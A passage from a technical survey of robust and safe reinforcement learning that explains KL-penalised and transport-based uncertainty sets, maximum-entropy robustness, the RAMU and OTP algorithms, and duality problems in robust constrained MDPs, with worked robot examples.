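for which every recorded next state provides an unbiased sample. Their algorithm, robust fitted Z-iteration, fits a function to these samples by least squares, recovers the action values from Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γβ ln Z(s, a), and repeats. Unlike robust fitted Q-iteration, it needs no second function for the dual variable, but it has a similar coverage condition.

The method becomes much less accurate when β is small. If values reach 20 and β is 1, Z can be as small as e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. A tiny error in Z then causes a large error in its logarithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error bound for robust fitted Z-iteration contains the factor β · exp(1/(β(1 − γ))). The regret bound that He and colleagues prove for ordinary runs contains the same factor, with the horizon H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Both H and 1/(1 − γ) are 20 in this table.

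| Price β | Factor in the error bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 54 |
| 5 | 273 |
| 2 | 44,000 |
| 1 | 485 million |

The data these bounds require grows with the square of the factor. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the exponential dependence came from the problem or from their proof. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) settles this for learners with a generative model. Its upper bounds have the same exponential dependence as the known lower bounds, so better proofs will not remove it. One advantage of the KL penalty over the KL set is that the bound from He and colleagues no longer needs a minimum transition probability.

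### Entropy bonuses

Many deep-learning algorithms already include a penalty on the policy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to each reward for the entropy of the policy's choice, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). The entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it chooses uniformly at random. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to show in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus alone makes policies robust.

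The claim is easiest to check for changes in the reward. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards 2 and 1. An opponent may lower each reward by some amount u, which can be negative, as long as the average of exp(u) over the two actions is at most 1. If a policy always takes the first action, the opponent can lower that action's reward by almost ln 2, or 0.69, leaving 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time and earns at least 1.62 on average. In general, the worst-case expected reward under these changes is the original expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus the logarithm of the number of actions. The last term is constant, so the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy also maximises the worst case.

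*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a kind of converse, that for any set of reward functions there is a maximum-entropy problem whose solution is robust over that set. The reward in that problem is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so one has to find the robust policy before one can define the problem.

Changes in the dynamics are harder. For episodes of T steps, Eysenbach and Levine train on a pessimistic reward r̄, which is (1/T) ln r plus the entropy of the next state. Let J be the total of this reward and the entropy bonus in the training environment. Their theorem gives T · exp(J) as a lower bound on the worst-case total of the original reward and the entropy bonus. The uncertainty set contains the models p for which

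E[ Σ over steps of ln( Σ over a and s′ of P(s′|s, a)/p(s′|s, a) ) ] ≤ L,

where the limit L is at least as large as the policy's entropy.

The bound cannot be right as printed. In a one-step task where two actions both give a reward of 1 and lead to the same state, the uniformly random policy has an entropy of ln 2. The lower bound is then 2, but the total it should bound is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The formula seems to lack a factor of exp(−L). With that factor, the bound becomes T · exp(J − L), which follows from Jensen's inequality.

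The correction makes the guarantee too weak to be useful in practice. With 4 actions and 10 possible next states, the training model's distance from itself is ln 40 per step, or about 74 over 20 steps, so L must be at least 74 for the set to include the training environment. The entropy terms in J can fully offset this only if both the actions and the next states are uniformly random. At half the maximum entropy, the bound is smaller by a factor of about 10^16. More entropy still raises the bound for a given L, so the link between entropy and robustness is real.

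The experiments are better evidence. Eysenbach and Levine trained a maximum-entropy policy and an ordinary one to put a peg in a hole with a simulated robot arm, then moved the hole in the most damaging direction. When they moved it 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, probably because it had learned many routes to the hole while the ordinary policy always took the same one. Both failed when the hole was moved farther. Maximum-entropy training also did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness on tasks with changed masses, but only with a large entropy bonus.

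*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that a large entropy bonus can make training fail on tasks that require precise control. The bonus also gives the engineer only one setting to adjust. Because the uncertainty set depends on the policy's randomness, the engineer cannot specify protection against a particular change, such as a torso up to 5 kilograms heavier.

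### Penalties that cover the dynamics

Derman and colleagues explain why a penalty on the policy is not enough. They prove that such a penalty corresponds to uncertainty about the rewards, with the transition model known. Uncertainty about transitions requires a penalty that also depends on the value function. For a policy that takes one definite action and a set of radius σ in ordinary Euclidean distance, they subtract

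σγ · √(Σ V(s)²)

from the ordinary Bellman update. Computing this takes hardly any longer than the update itself, which explains the 0.02 seconds on the grid.

In the usual example, the square root is 11.8, so a radius of 0.1 lowers the next state's expected value from 7.2 to 6.02 before discounting. The probabilities in the worst "model" are about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.18, which add up to 0.85 because the set is not limited to probability distributions. The missing 0.15 has the same effect as a 0.15 probability of moving to a state with value zero. If the set contained only probability distributions, the worst case would be 6.63. The formula is therefore conservative, but adding a constant to every reward makes it more pessimistic.

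Their proof that the updates converge requires the radius to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.95 and 100 states. The radius must also be no larger than a second quantity, a minimum over non-negative vectors of length one, whose interpretation they call unclear. This minimum equals the smallest transition probability from the state in question. If any next state is impossible in training, the minimum is zero and the proof allows no uncertainty. This applies to the walking robot, because its short strides never fail. The method may still converge beyond these limits, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

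### Putting the risk measure over models

A risk measure ρ summarises a random cost in a single number, usually above the average. The KL-penalised value with its sign reversed is one example, called the entropic risk measure. Zhang, Hu and Li prove a general equivalence between penalised robust problems and problems that apply a convex risk measure to the next state's value at every step.

In those problems, the risk measure acts on the randomness of the training environment. A deterministic simulator has no randomness, so neither a KL penalty nor a KL set gives any protection there.

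Queeney and Benosman avoid this by applying the risk measure to uncertainty about the model. In their method, Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), the engineer chooses a probability distribution μ over transition models, separately for each state and action. Each model p gives a learning target, r + γE_p[Q(s′, a′)] for rewards and the same expression with c in place of r for costs. RAMU averages over the randomness within each model, then applies the risk measure ρ to the distribution of targets across models, so it works even if every model is deterministic.

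They use coherent distortion risk measures. For costs, a risk measure is coherent if it has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling the cost doubles the risk.
- Convexity: the risk of a weighted average of two costs is at most the same weighted average of their risks.

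The entropic risk measure fails the third test, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes. This is why doubling the rewards changed how much protection β gave.

A distortion risk measure uses a non-decreasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, to decide how much weight the worst outcomes get. For n equally likely costs sorted from highest to lowest, the i-th cost gets the weight

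w_i = g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n).

The measure is coherent exactly when g is concave, which means the weights never increase from the worst cost to the best. Setting g(u) = u gives the ordinary average. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 40 percent. Queeney and Benosman mainly use the Wang transform, g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The parameter η sets the degree of caution, and they choose 0.75.

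| Cost target | Average | CVaR, worst 40 percent | Wang transform, η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.464 |
| 26 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.227 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.152 |
| 22 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Result | 24 | 28 | 26.7 |

For rewards, the order is reversed, so the lowest target gets the largest weight. If the same five numbers were reward targets, the Wang transform would give 21.3.

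### Why this is a robust problem

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an opponent can change the models' weights within limits. Their proof uses the dual representation, a result that holds for every coherent risk measure. For five equally likely models, the result can be proved in a few lines.

Sort the costs so that Z₁ ≥ Z₂ ≥ … ≥ Z₅. The opponent assigns weights q₁ to q₅ that add up to 1, but no k models may together receive more than g(k/5). With the Wang transform above, this means at most 46.4 percent for any one model, 69.0 percent for any two, 84.2 percent for any three and 94.4 percent for any four. The weighted cost is

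Σ q_i Z_i = Z₅ + Σ from k = 1 to 4 of (Z_k − Z_{k+1}) · (q₁ + … + q_k).

None of the differences is negative, and each sum of weights is at most g(k/5). Replacing each sum with its limit gives the upper bound Σ w_i Z_i, which is the distortion risk measure. The opponent can reach this bound by choosing q = w, which is within the limits because the weights in w never increase, so no k of them add up to more than the first k. The risk measure is therefore the highest average cost that any permitted reweighting can produce.

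The same argument applies at every state and action. Because μ is rectangular, the opponent can choose the worst weights separately for each of them, and the RAMU value is the worst expected total over all these choices. For rewards, the proof is the same with the signs reversed. The problem therefore becomes

maximise, over policies π, the minimum over permitted reweightings of the average reward, subject to: the maximum over permitted reweightings of the average cost is at most B.

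The equivalence also shows that learning converges. Choosing a model with probabilities q and then drawing a next state from it is the same as drawing the next state from one blended model, Σ q_i p_i. The RAMU update is therefore an ordinary robust Bellman operator whose uncertainty set contains all the permitted blends. Like every such operator, it is a contraction with a unique fixed point. The learner finds the worst blend by sorting the targets, so it doesn't have to solve for it separately.

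### Blends of models and single models

The guarantee covers blends, which is weaker than covering every model that μ can produce. Suppose the walking robot may carry one of five equally likely torsos. Depending on the torso, it falls 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20 percent of the time with long strides, and 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent with short ones. The Wang transform blends these into fall rates of 16.8 and 1.5 percent. The RAMU values are about 8.0 for long strides and 8.8 for short ones, so the policy takes short strides. With the heaviest torso, short strides earn only 8.5, which is below their RAMU value. This is consistent with the theorem because no permitted reweighting puts all the weight on the heaviest torso.

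With a continuous range of models, the worst 1 percent can receive just under 6 percent of the weight, and any single model receives none. Costs are weighted the same way, so a policy that meets its budget for every permitted blend may still exceed it under some individual model. An engineer who needs the limit to hold for each torso has to use an ordinary uncertainty set or a much more cautious risk measure. In return, extreme but unlikely models have only a modest effect on RAMU's policy.

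The choice of risk measure matters in practice. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also applies a risk measure over models, found that using CVaR led to lower costs than using the average in changed environments, but when the change was small, the policy that was best in training kept its advantage.

### The algorithm

A learner restricted to one environment has no other models to sample from, so Queeney and Benosman make them by altering the data. If a transition moves the robot from s to s′, they replace the next state with

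s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random percentage, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. They draw it uniformly between −20 and 20 percent, so the average change is 10 percent. Suppose the robot's hip moved 10 centimetres forward and 2 centimetres down. Draws of 15 and −5 percent would change this to 11.5 centimetres forward and 1.9 down. The result is a virtual transition, a recorded transition whose next state the learner alters after collection and uses only to compute targets.

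The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the unaltered training environment and store the transitions.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions, and make five altered next states for each one.
3. Compute the usual reward and cost targets at each altered state, using the current value networks and an action from the current policy.
4. Sort the five reward targets from lowest to highest and the five cost targets from highest to lowest, and combine each list using the Wang weights.
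5. Train the reward and cost networks towards these two numbers.
6. Update the policy to increase the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within budget.

Steps 1 and 6 are the same as in ordinary safe reinforcement learning, so engineers can add the method to many existing algorithms. It needs five target calculations per transition and a sort, but no adversary or inner optimisation. Each target uses one sampled next state instead of an expectation, which introduces errors that the theorem does not cover. In tests, RAMU policies met their cost limits in changed environments more often than policies from ordinary safe training.

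The engineer can choose the range of percentages without knowing the physics, but it is then hard to tell which physical changes the range covers. Extra friction that shortens every movement by 10 percent fits the formula well. A sideways push on a robot walking perfectly straight is outside the range, as it was with the movement-based transport set. Scaling a successful stride by 20 percent may also never produce a fall, even if a heavier torso would cause one. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the method's robustness depends on the engineer's choice of μ and ρ.

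Small changes can also add up over many steps and take the robot to states missing from the log, where the value networks can only extrapolate.

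## Training against worst-case virtual transitions

RAMU alters recorded movements by random percentages and gives the worst results the most weight. Queeney and colleagues' Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) instead trains a network to find the most harmful percentages. Neither method alters the runs themselves. OTP is meant to give a stronger guarantee, because its worst case covers every model in a transport set, while RAMU's covers only blends of models.

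### The transport dual

In a transport set, an opponent may move next states anywhere, provided that the average price of the moves is at most σ. With continuous states there are far too many such models to search. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a formula that needs a search over only one number, λ. They wanted upper bounds on quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, so they maximised. For a reward value the signs reverse, and the formula becomes

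min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P[ min over y of (V(y) + λ · d(s′, y)) ] − λσ },

where s′ is a next state from training, y is the state that replaces it, and d(s′, y) is the price of the change.

One half of the proof shows that every λ ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose a plan for moving next states keeps the average of d(s′, y) at or below σ. Adding λ times (that average − σ) to the average of V(y) then cannot raise it, so the average of V(y) is at least the average of [V(y) + λ · d(s′, y)] minus λσ. Replacing each y with the one that minimizes the bracketed term cannot raise this bound. The result no longer depends on the plan, so it also holds for the worst one.

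For the other half, let W(t) be the lowest average value of any plan whose average distance d(s′, y) is at most t. Mixing two plans in equal parts averages both their distances and their values, so W is convex, and some straight line touches it at σ and stays on or below it everywhere else. Increasing t never raises W, so the line's slope is −λ for some λ ≥ 0. Any plan with average distance t then has an average value of at least W(σ) − λ(t − σ), so its average of V(y) + λ · d(s′, y), minus λσ, is at least W(σ). This includes the plan that picks the y minimizing V(y) + λ · d(s′, y) for every s′, so the bound is exact with this λ.

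This argument assumes that values are bounded and σ is positive. Blanchet and Murthy's proof is much longer because it also covers random quantities such as the whole path of an insurer's reserves over time.

In the example with next states worth 10, 6 and 2, one step apart, the best λ is 4. Each step then adds a penalty of 4 and lowers the value by 4, so no move makes the bracket smaller. The average stays at 7.2, and subtracting 4 × 0.1 gives the worst case of 6.8. The bound is 6.7 with λ = 5 and 5.6 with λ = 3.

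### From models to shifted next states

The formula still contains a search over y for every next state. Queeney and colleagues turn this into something a network can learn. Their Theorem 1 replaces the search over models with a search for a function g that maps each recorded next state to an altered one:

minimise E_P[V(g(s′))] over functions g, subject to: E_P[d(s′, g(s′))] is at most σ.

The proof starts from the dual of this new problem, which adds a penalty of λ times the distance d. Since g can treat every s′ separately, the best g maps each s′ to the y with the smallest V(y) + λ · d(s′, y). That gives the dual formula above, so the two problems share a dual. The last step takes the best λ and the corresponding g. If this g uses the whole budget (or λ is zero and g stays within it), its average value equals the worst case over models. This condition can fail when several choices of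 y tie. In the three-state example, the worst plan moves only a fifth of the best state's probability, which no function can do.

When the theorem applies, the robust Bellman update for rewards is

r(s, a) + γ · E_P[V(g(s′))].

This update differs from an ordinary one only in the next state, and all its samples come from the training environment. For costs, a second function raises the expected cost as far as the budget allows.

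The theorem has two assumptions. Assumption 1 requires the reward value function to be lower semicontinuous, which means that it may drop suddenly at a point but may not jump up there, and the cost value function to satisfy the reverse. Both must have finite averages under the training model. Neural networks with the usual activations are continuous, so this assumption is easy to satisfy. Assumption 2 requires that some plan attains the worst case instead of only approaching it. This would fail if, say, the value kept falling as a coordinate grew without limit while the price levelled off. Restricting next states to a closed and bounded region rules that out.

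### The algorithm

OTP adds two small networks to an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method. Each takes a state, an action and the recorded next state, and outputs a percentage change δ for every coordinate. As in RAMU, the learner multiplies the recorded movement in each coordinate by 1 + δ. Measured by percentage change, the size of this alteration is the average of δ² over the coordinates. Queeney and colleagues set the budget for these alterations at 0.02² = 0.0004, which corresponds to changes of about 2 percent.

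The learner collects and samples transitions exactly as in RAMU. For each batch, it then takes these steps:

1. Adjust the first perturbation network to lower the reward value of the altered next states, and the second to raise their cost value.
2. Compute the targets r + γV_r and c + γV_c, taking V_r at the first network's altered state and V_c at the second's.
3. Train the reward and cost value networks towards these targets.
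4. Update the policy as the underlying safe method normally would, but using the robust value networks.

A multiplier, λ, enforces the budget of 0.0004 in step 1. The first network minimises the average of V_r plus λ × (average price − 0.0004). λ rises when the average price is above the budget and falls when it is below. The second network has its own multiplier. The code also clips every percentage to between −4 and 4.

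The budget applies to the average over the batch, so the networks can concentrate their changes on the transitions where changes do the most harm. Queeney and colleagues note that clipping could enforce a limit at every state and action instead.

### One update by hand

Suppose the state consists of the forward position and height of a robot's hip. In one recorded step, the hip moved 10 centimetres forward and dropped 2 centimetres. The reward was 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the reward network's output for the next state is 50. Near that state, the output rises by 0.3 for each centimetre forward and by 2 for each centimetre of height.

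Changing the forward movement by a fraction δ₁ changes the value by 10 × 0.3 × δ₁ = 3δ₁. Changing the drop by a fraction δ₂ changes the value by −4δ₂, because a longer drop leaves the hip lower. If this transition has the average budget, (δ₁² + δ₂²)/2 can be at most 0.0004. The most harmful choice is then δ₁ = −1.7 percent and δ₂ = +2.3 percent. The virtual hip moves 9.83 centimetres forward and drops 2.05 centimetres, which lowers its value by 0.14. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 49.86 = 50.36, compared with 50.50 in ordinary training.

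Now suppose the cost network assigns the same next state a value of 5, which rises by 0.4 for each centimetre forward and falls by 1.5 for each centimetre of added height. The recorded step was shortened for the reward network, but the second perturbation network should lengthen it for the cost network, increasing the forward movement by 2.3 percent and the drop by 1.7 percent. With no immediate cost, this raises the cost target from 4.95 to 5.09.

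The reward network's multiplier, λ, settles at about 177 in this example. At λ = 100, the network would produce changes of −3 and +4 percent, which together use 0.00125, about three times the budget, so λ would rise. If the batch also contained a transition whose value was one-tenth as sensitive, a single λ for both would settle at about 126. The sensitive transition would then get changes of about 2.8 percent and the other about 0.3 percent. In training, the networks take only a small gradient step on each batch, so they approach these numbers gradually.

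In this two-coordinate example, RAMU's random changes of up to 20 percent would lower the value by about 0.3 on average, twice as much as OTP at a setting of 2 percent. But random changes to many coordinates partly cancel, while OTP's network can make all of its changes harmful at once. If the value is roughly linear and the coordinates matter about equally, OTP becomes more pessimistic than RAMU at around ten coordinates.

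### Live adversaries and adjustable simulators

An adversary that acts during the training runs makes the robot behave less safely while it learns. Queeney and colleagues compared OTP with a method in which an adversary, trained to cause as much cost as possible, takes over the robot's action 10 percent of the time. On these tasks, cost means that a joint has left its acceptable range. On a simulated four-legged robot, the adversarial method produced policies with almost no cost in use, but it had the highest cost of all the methods during training, while OTP had the lowest. On a real machine, the extra training cost would mean extra wear or damage.

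Other methods had used transport distances before OTP, but with more access to the simulator. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) searches for the worst settings of a simulator's physical parameters while limiting the average transport distance from the original dynamics. It estimates which way to move the parameters by running the simulator at slightly different settings.

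They had first tried neural networks as the worst-case models, but gave them up for a reason that is relevant to OTP. On CartPole, the networks produced physically impossible transitions that changed the pole's angle without changing its angular velocity. The problem got worse in larger tasks. Changing the parameters of a physics simulator avoids this because every setting describes a possible machine.

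OTP's altered transitions can be inconsistent in the same way, since the network may increase the change in an angle while reducing the change in its velocity. The percentage form and the 4 percent clip keep the inconsistency small. Including impossible models in the set does not invalidate a worst-case bound, but it may lower the policy's reward by training it to guard against motions that cannot happen.

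*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) also aims to handle changed dynamics without modelling the disturbance in advance. Instead of a separate adversary, it uses a penalty based on gradients, much as the hand calculation above used the slopes of the value function. Reusing recorded runs does not by itself protect against changed dynamics. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) estimate worst-case returns from runs already collected, but their worst case is over errors in what the agent observes.

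### Adversaries inside a learned model

OTP alters single recorded steps. An adversary can instead alter a learned model of the dynamics, so that the policy trains on whole simulated runs with worse dynamics. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) trains one network to predict the next state as a Gaussian distribution. It trains a second network to change the mean and spread of that prediction so as to minimise the KL divergence from the original prediction plus a multiple of the expected return. This is the KL-penalised problem of the previous section, with β equal to 1 divided by that multiple.

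This adversary can move a prediction further when the model is more random. If the value is linear, the adversary's best option is to shift each coordinate by its variance times the slope of the value, divided by β. With β = 1 and a slope of 0.3 per centimetre, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre shifts by 0.3 centimetres, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres shifts by 0.003 centimetres. A KL set is no use around a deterministic simulator, so Herremans and colleagues add a little noise to the actions. The runs are then not strictly ordinary, but adding the noise doesn't require access to the simulator's parameters.

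On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary network learned to make the torso turn faster and the leg joints move more slowly. Both changes make the robot harder to control, which suggests that the adversary's changes were physically sensible. Policies trained with the adversary were usually more robust to changes in the environment than policies trained by the same method without it. The paper has no theorem about the trained policy.

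Huang and colleagues prove a bound for the learned diffusion model described earlier. For transport sets, they apply the dual formula directly, which requires searching the whole state space. OTP's network avoids that search but learns only an approximate answer.

Their theorem bounds the gap between the final policy's robust return and the best possible one. With a large enough log and enough samples from the model, the gap shrinks as

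n^(−2/((d + 2)(d + 3))),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of fresh transitions per round and d counts the coordinates of the state and action together. This is very slow. For the two-coordinate hip with a single motor command, d is 3 and the exponent is −1/15, so halving the bound takes about 33,000 times as many transitions in every round. For KL sets, the log must also grow exponentially in a power of n.

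The theorem also requires the training model to assign every next state a probability density above some fixed minimum, whatever the action. This excludes deterministic simulators and assumes away most of the difficulty of support shift. The paper has no experiments, so it is best read as showing that such a method can work in principle.

For the KL set, Kim and Sreenath use an adversarial network to predict the best ν in the KL dual formula for each state and action, rather than to alter next states. They prove that the update remains a contraction when the prediction is imperfect. They also prove that an error of size e in the dual variable changes the target by at most a constant times e², because the formula is flat at its maximum. In the three-state example, using ν = 5 instead of the best value, 7.3, lowers the result only from 5.76 to 5.65. Any ν gives a value at or below the true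 worst case, so a poor prediction can only make the target too pessimistic.

The loss printed for this network does not quite fit the theory, because it lowers the target, while the dual formula requires the ν that maximizes it. The pseudocode corrects the network's prediction with a numerical search before using it, so the method as written still needs the search that the network was meant to replace. Like other KL methods, this one needs some spread in the next states, which Kim and Sreenath get from simulators with varied physics rather than from a single environment.

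### Robustness after training

All of these methods fix the radius or penalty before training, and changing it requires retraining. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and adds the adversary when the robot is in use. The method starts with an ordinary agent that has a policy, a value network and a learned model of the training environment. Before each action, the agent simulates several plans in the model. After every simulated step, one to three gradient steps move the predicted next state in the direction that lowers its value most, within a fixed distance. The agent then acts on the plan that does best under these changes. The set is a transport set like OTP's, but it uses ordinary distance to measure how far a state has moved.

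The weak point is the value network, which gives the ordinary value and not the robust one. If the agent looks one step ahead, the calculation is a single robust Bellman update applied to the ordinary value. For the walking robot, with radii of 0.1 for long strides and 0.02 for short ones, that update gives

- long stride: 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10.5 ≈ 9.6
- short stride: 1 + 0.9 × 0.98 × 10.5 ≈ 10.3

The agent would correctly switch to short strides, but their true robust value is 8.5, so an engineer could not guarantee the figure of 10.3. With longer plans, the method loses even its link to the Bellman update. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, but argue that it should work when the same events are bad under both values, as with a fall that ends the episode and makes both zero.

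In tests on Hopper, longer plans and a moderately larger radius made the policy more robust, until errors in the learned model outweighed the benefit. The adversary and the planner both push the simulation towards states that are rare in the model's training data. The method therefore trains several models and stops a simulated run early when their predictions differ too much. Without this check, the agent for Reacher, a simulated robot arm, did worse than it did without planning.

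Planning each decision on Hopper also took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics card, so the agent could make at most about 11 decisions a second. That may be too slow for a robot that has to catch itself when it stumbles.

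## Adding a safety constraint that holds in every covered environment

A policy can earn high reward in every covered environment and still damage the robot in some of them. The robust constrained problem excludes such policies by maximizing worst-case reward only over policies whose worst-case expected cost stays within a budget B. Good methods exist for robust problems without a budget and for problems with a budget but no model uncertainty, but the two kinds of method do not combine.

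### Two worst cases at once

For the walking robot, one model is worst for both reward and cost, because every fall ends the reward and adds to the cost. In other tasks, the two worst cases can differ. Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 5 for bumps and scrapes. In model A, it carries a light load and moves fast, and a policy earns 10 at a cost of 8. In model B, the load is heavy and the robot slow, and the same policy earns 6 at a cost of 3. The policy is unsafe because it exceeds the budget in A, but an engineer who checks the cost only in the model with the lowest reward would check B and miss the violation.

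The shortcut of training one adversary against the reward minus λ times the cost can give a higher value than taking the worst reward and the worst cost separately. With λ = 0.5, the policy scores 10 − 4 = 6 in model A and 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 in model B, so the adversary chooses B and the result is 4.5. Combining the worst reward, from B, with the worst cost, from A, gives 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2.

This error can sustain itself. Constrained learning usually raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. Here the learner measures a cost of 3 in the adversary's model, so it lowers λ. The adversary chooses B whenever λ is below 0.8, so the learner never detects the violation in A.

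The budget has to hold in every model, including those where the reward is high, so the figure of 2 is not too pessimistic, even though no single environment combines a reward of 6 with a cost of 8. To account for this requirement, OTP, RAMU and *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) give an ordinary constrained learner separate robust critics for reward and cost.

Separate worst cases make the calculation much harder, though, because the score is now a sum of two values from two different models, and no single Bellman equation describes it. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain why the standard tools fail. Dynamic programming handles robustness but can't handle budgets. Linear programming can handle budgets, but it fails once robustness is required because the robust problem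 is not convex. The remaining option is to adjust the policy step by step with a multiplier, which has its own problems.

### Why a multiplier can miss the best safe policy

A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward in a single score. Ordinary constrained learning relies on strong duality, which means that with the right multiplier, the best achievable score equals the best reward achievable within the cost limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state problem in which strong duality fails.

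We can read their example as a robot that is either working or charging. Each step at work earns 1 point. At every such step, the robot heads for the charger with probability x, and it gets there with a probability that lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of charging it returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted amount of charging must be at least 0.1 in the worst case. (Ma and colleagues print a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, since the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. With 0.1 the example works.)

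If the engineer knew the probability of reaching the charger, the discounted totals for work and charging would always add up to 2, because every step is one or the other. The trade-off would be a straight line. With model uncertainty, the worst case for work is a charger that is easy to reach, and the worst case for charging is one that is hard to reach. The two totals come from different models and no longer add up to 2. Instead,

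worst-case work = 3 / (1 + worst-case charging) − 1,

which is a curve that sags below the straight line between its ends. The last column of the table gives the score at the best price, λ ≈ 2.45, which is work plus λ times the charging above 0.1.

| Chance x of heading for the charger | Worst-case work | Worst-case charging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
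| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The middle row is the best policy of this kind that meets the requirement, but it scores less than both extremes. At every other value of the Lagrange multiplier, at least one extreme scores higher. A learner that always maximises the score therefore jumps between never charging and always trying to charge. The duality gap is 1.755 − 1.727 = 0.028.

The gap closes if the robot tosses a weighted coin once, before the run, to decide how it will behave throughout. With probability 45 percent it tries to charge at every step, and otherwise it never charges. Its worst-case charging is then 0.1 and its worst-case work is 1.755. In an ordinary problem, a robot without memory could imitate this coin by choosing the right x. Here it would need x = 0.37 to match the work total in one model and x = 0.42 to match the charging total in the other, so no single x matches both.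 Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof, by Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, that strong duality does hold over a different class of policies. The coin is a dubious remedy for safety, however, because the robot never charges in 55 percent of runs and meets the requirement only on average.

A second problem is that learning can stop at a poor policy even if the constraint has the right weight. Kitamura and colleagues built an example with two models in which a small change of policy that improves the objective in one model worsens the constraint in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so learning stops at a policy that is worse than the best one by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

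A better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty altogether. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, even with a rectangular uncertainty set. An algorithm that always found a near-optimal safe policy in time polynomial in the number of states and 1/ε would therefore solve every NP problem efficiently. Readers can use this to check a claimed bound of this kind, which must depend on some other quantity that can become huge, leave an error that never goes away, or be wrong. A related construction in the same paper uses many cost functions at once, so problems with a single budget may be easier in practice.

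### Switching, thresholds and steeper penalties

The simplest replacement for a multiplier is to work on one thing at a time. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, estimates the robust value of the objective and of every constraint at each iteration. If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, the next step improves that constraint alone. If all the constraints hold but the objective has dropped below the best value on record, the next step improves the objective. If the policy passes every test, the algorithm records it and updates the record. (As printed, the pseudocode changes only the record in this last case, so the policy would stop improving there. A working version needs a reward step as well.)

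After T iterations, the worst-case reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best, and the constraint violation has a bound of the same order. Here c is the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set, which can be twice the radius. Reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² iterations and 1/ε⁴ samples, but the error of order c remains however much data the learner collects. Ma and colleagues omitted this term from their first version and added it after a discussion with reviewers exposed a mistake in the proof. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the robust method, because a learner that ignores model uncertainty should, they say, have a bound of the same form.

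RRPO was tested in a small grid world where the short path to the goal runs beside obstacles and a longer path avoids them. Moves never slipped in training but did in testing. RRPO learned the longer path, while the same kind of method without robustness learned the short one. The experiment used an uncertainty set based on ordinary distance between probability vectors, which helped because a KL set would have contained no slips.

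RRPO collects its data by running the current policy in the training environment, but its proof requires more than single-environment training. The proof assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability under its worst-case model, and that the robust value estimates are accurate everywhere. Ma and colleagues suggest satisfying the first assumption by starting runs in random states, which amounts to resetting the robot to chosen states. The second assumption treats the problem of support shift as already solved.

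Kitamura and colleagues use a threshold instead. They treat the objective as a cost f to keep low and write h for the worst-case amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. For a target y, they look for a policy that makes

max{ f(π) − y, h(π) }

as small as possible. If the result is at most zero, some safe policy achieves y, and the search tries a lower target. If not, it tries a higher one. This is the epigraph form. Each step follows the gradient of whichever term is larger, so the two gradients can't cancel.

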